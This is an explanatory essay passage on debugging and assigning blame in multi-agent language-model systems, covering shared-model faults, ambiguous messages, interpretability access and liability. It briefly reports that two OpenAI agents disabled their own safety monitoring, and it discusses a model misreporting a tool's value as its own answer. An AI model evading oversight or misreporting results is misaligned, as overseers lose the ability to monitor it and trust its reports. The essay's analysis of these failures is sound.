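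Direct evidence about what happens when components share a model is scarcer than the amount of discussion suggests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats joint failure among agents that share a model as established, but notes that one precise estimate, a joint error rate 3.53 times what independence predicts, comes from older statistical classifiers rather than language models. That study also did not compare agents that shared a model with agents that did not.

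A trace can be misleading when components share a fault. Suppose the shop's retriever and checker use the same language model, which tends to treat any document headed "official" as current. The log shows a mistake by each component, so an engineer may rewrite both prompts when a single flaw in the weights caused both mistakes. If she asks the same model to find the fault in the log, it may find nothing wrong with either step. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

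An interface does let her test for this by replacing the checker with another company's model, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the request. If the new checker rejects the old policy, the original model is the most likely source of the fault. She then has good reason to look inside that model, because whatever she finds may apply to every component that uses it.

### Messages that do not settle the matter

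A log works best when components exchange exact values. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that answered questions using a water-chemistry simulator. The right value was known, so the researchers could search every tool result for it and tell whether an agent had seen it and whether it had used it. In one run, they could locate the error without examining the model's activations. The agent never opened the simulator's report, which gave a pH of 2.751. It read 2.75065 in a file it had created, truncated the number, and chose the wrong answer.

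Ordinary language leaves more room for dispute. Suppose the shop's checker writes "refund in full", and a calculator built on a language model includes the delivery charge, which the shop does not refund. The log contains the exact words but not how either component interpreted them. An investigator with the calculator's weights could look for features related to delivery charges. The designers could avoid the problem by having the checker send a percentage and a list of the charges it applies to.

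Other failures can't be traced to a single message. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs and found that isolated first mistakes mattered less than what agents did afterwards, when they failed to recover or agreed with one another without checking. The patterns varied with the task and the number of agents, so adding more agents as a safeguard might produce a different kind of failure instead.

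*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that some accidents happen even when every component works as designed. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that even explaining the internals of each component may not explain the system, because each output can become a later input and change the conditions under which other components work. A busy system could also produce thousands of these internal explanations for one failure.

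For these failures, the trace is still the better starting point, because it includes all the components. But the fault may be in a rule for how the components work together, such as accepting an answer when most agents agree.

### Who can look inside, and who is responsible

Anthropic could explain the 491 because it had the model and could build tools for it. It trained an SAE on a snapshot of Opus 4.6 from late in its development and turned an earlier snapshot into an activation oracle. A business that rents the model can do neither. It also cannot repeat the published experiment exactly, because Anthropic withheld the system prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released NLAs for several open models, so a business that runs one of those can examine its activations if it has the expertise and computing power.

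The shop in the refund example can still keep a trace of its own pipeline. But it may not receive the rented model's full reasoning, and it can't guarantee that the provider will keep the same version available for a replay. To learn why the checker accepted an old policy, the shop may have to ask the developer, which has a stake in the answer.

Even a developer with full access may lack an explanation for a failure. In October 2026, OpenAI knew what two of its agents had done to weaken safety monitoring but could not explain to its own satisfaction why they had done it, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News report.

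Separate components can help to assign responsibility, but a log is rarely enough on its own. If the retriever returned last year's policy, its supplier may be responsible because the retriever ranked that policy first, or the shop's staff may be responsible because they left it in the folder. Which of them is responsible depends on their contract and instructions. If one company supplies the model behind every component, separating the components does not divide the responsibility.

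In a monolithic model, the developer supplied every attention head, so finding a faulty one does not identify another responsible party. But an internal investigation may still find that a contractor supplied faulty training data, or that the model followed an outdated policy the shop had included in the request.

If the model had falsely reported 491 in a commercial service, the trace would have been enough to hold the tool's supplier responsible for the 492 and the model's developer responsible for misreporting it. The attribution graph would not have shifted responsibility from one to the other, but it would have made an accusation of deliberate deception harder to support. It would also have given the developer a reason to work on how the model handles conflicts between its own answers and a tool's.
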